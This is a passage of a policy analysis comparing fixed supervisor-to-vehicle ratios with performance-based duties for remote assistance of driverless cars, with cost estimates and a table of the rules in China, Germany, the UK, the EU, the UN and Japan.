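The act does not set a ratio. In the town of Eiheiji, one person has supervised three small automated carts on a former railway line. That matches the Chinese minimum, but supervising three slow carts on a closed path takes far less attention than supervising three taxis in Wuhan.

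### A fixed ratio or a duty to perform

A fixed ratio is easy to check because an inspector can visit an operations centre at any hour and compare the number of staff with the number of vehicles. The company can't satisfy the rule by making its cars slower to ask for help, and it doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. A ratio also forces the company to pay for spare staff before a power cut, rather than explain a shortage afterwards.

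Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council argues in *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* that driverless cars need a professional backup driver until companies prove them safer than human drivers. A cautious regulator that accepts this has good reason to begin with a strict ratio of supervisors to cars and relax it as evidence arrives. One supervisor for three cars is also defensible if that person really has to watch all three constantly.

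The number of vehicles is a poor measure of how much work remote assistants have. Under a fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles, a fleet that needs an answer every 1,000 miles would have to hire as many people as a fleet of the same size that needs one every 10. Under the Chinese ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 assistants on duty in February 2026 instead of about 70. At $18 an hour, they would have cost $7.56 a ride instead of 53 cents.

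More staff would not necessarily give better answers, either. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the assistant in Austin was overloaded. A performance duty can cover the accuracy of assistants' answers, while a staffing ratio covers only how many assistants are on duty. A performance duty also lets a company choose the cheapest way to be safe, whether by using more people, clearer screens or cars that need less help.

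For fleets whose remote staff answer requests for help, a performance duty is probably better than a fixed staffing ratio, but only if it sets numerical targets. A duty to "respond without delay" is harder to enforce than a ratio of one worker to three vehicles. A regulator could require companies to answer 99 per cent of urgent requests within 30 seconds, including during the worst hour of each quarter, and test a sample of the answers for mistakes. California's time limit for answering emergency workers' calls is a small example of such a rule. To enforce the duty, the regulator would need the companies' logs, which Germany's authority can already demand.

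None of the regulatory systems below requires companies to publish how often remote staff intervene. California's public count of stops has gaps, but it gives outsiders more information.

| System | Fixed staffing ratio? | Who is responsible | Records of remote interventions | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, at least one person for three "fully autonomous" taxis | The operating company, which must employ safety officers | Remote commands in the 90 seconds before an accident or system failure; key operating data go live to local authorities | No requirement |
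| Germany | No | The keeper, who must provide a technical supervisor | Approved manoeuvres and outside commands, available to the federal authority | No, but researchers may receive data |
| United Kingdom | No | The authorised entity for driving, the licensed operator for problems on the journey | Left to regulations and licence conditions | A yearly government report on general performance |
| European Union | No | The manufacturer for the approved system; national law for the operation | Requests and replies, stored by the vehicle | No requirement |
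| United Nations | No | Left largely to national law | No general duty on operators | No requirement |
| Japan | No | The permit holder, through an appointed supervisor | Accident and trip records under the older guideline | No requirement |
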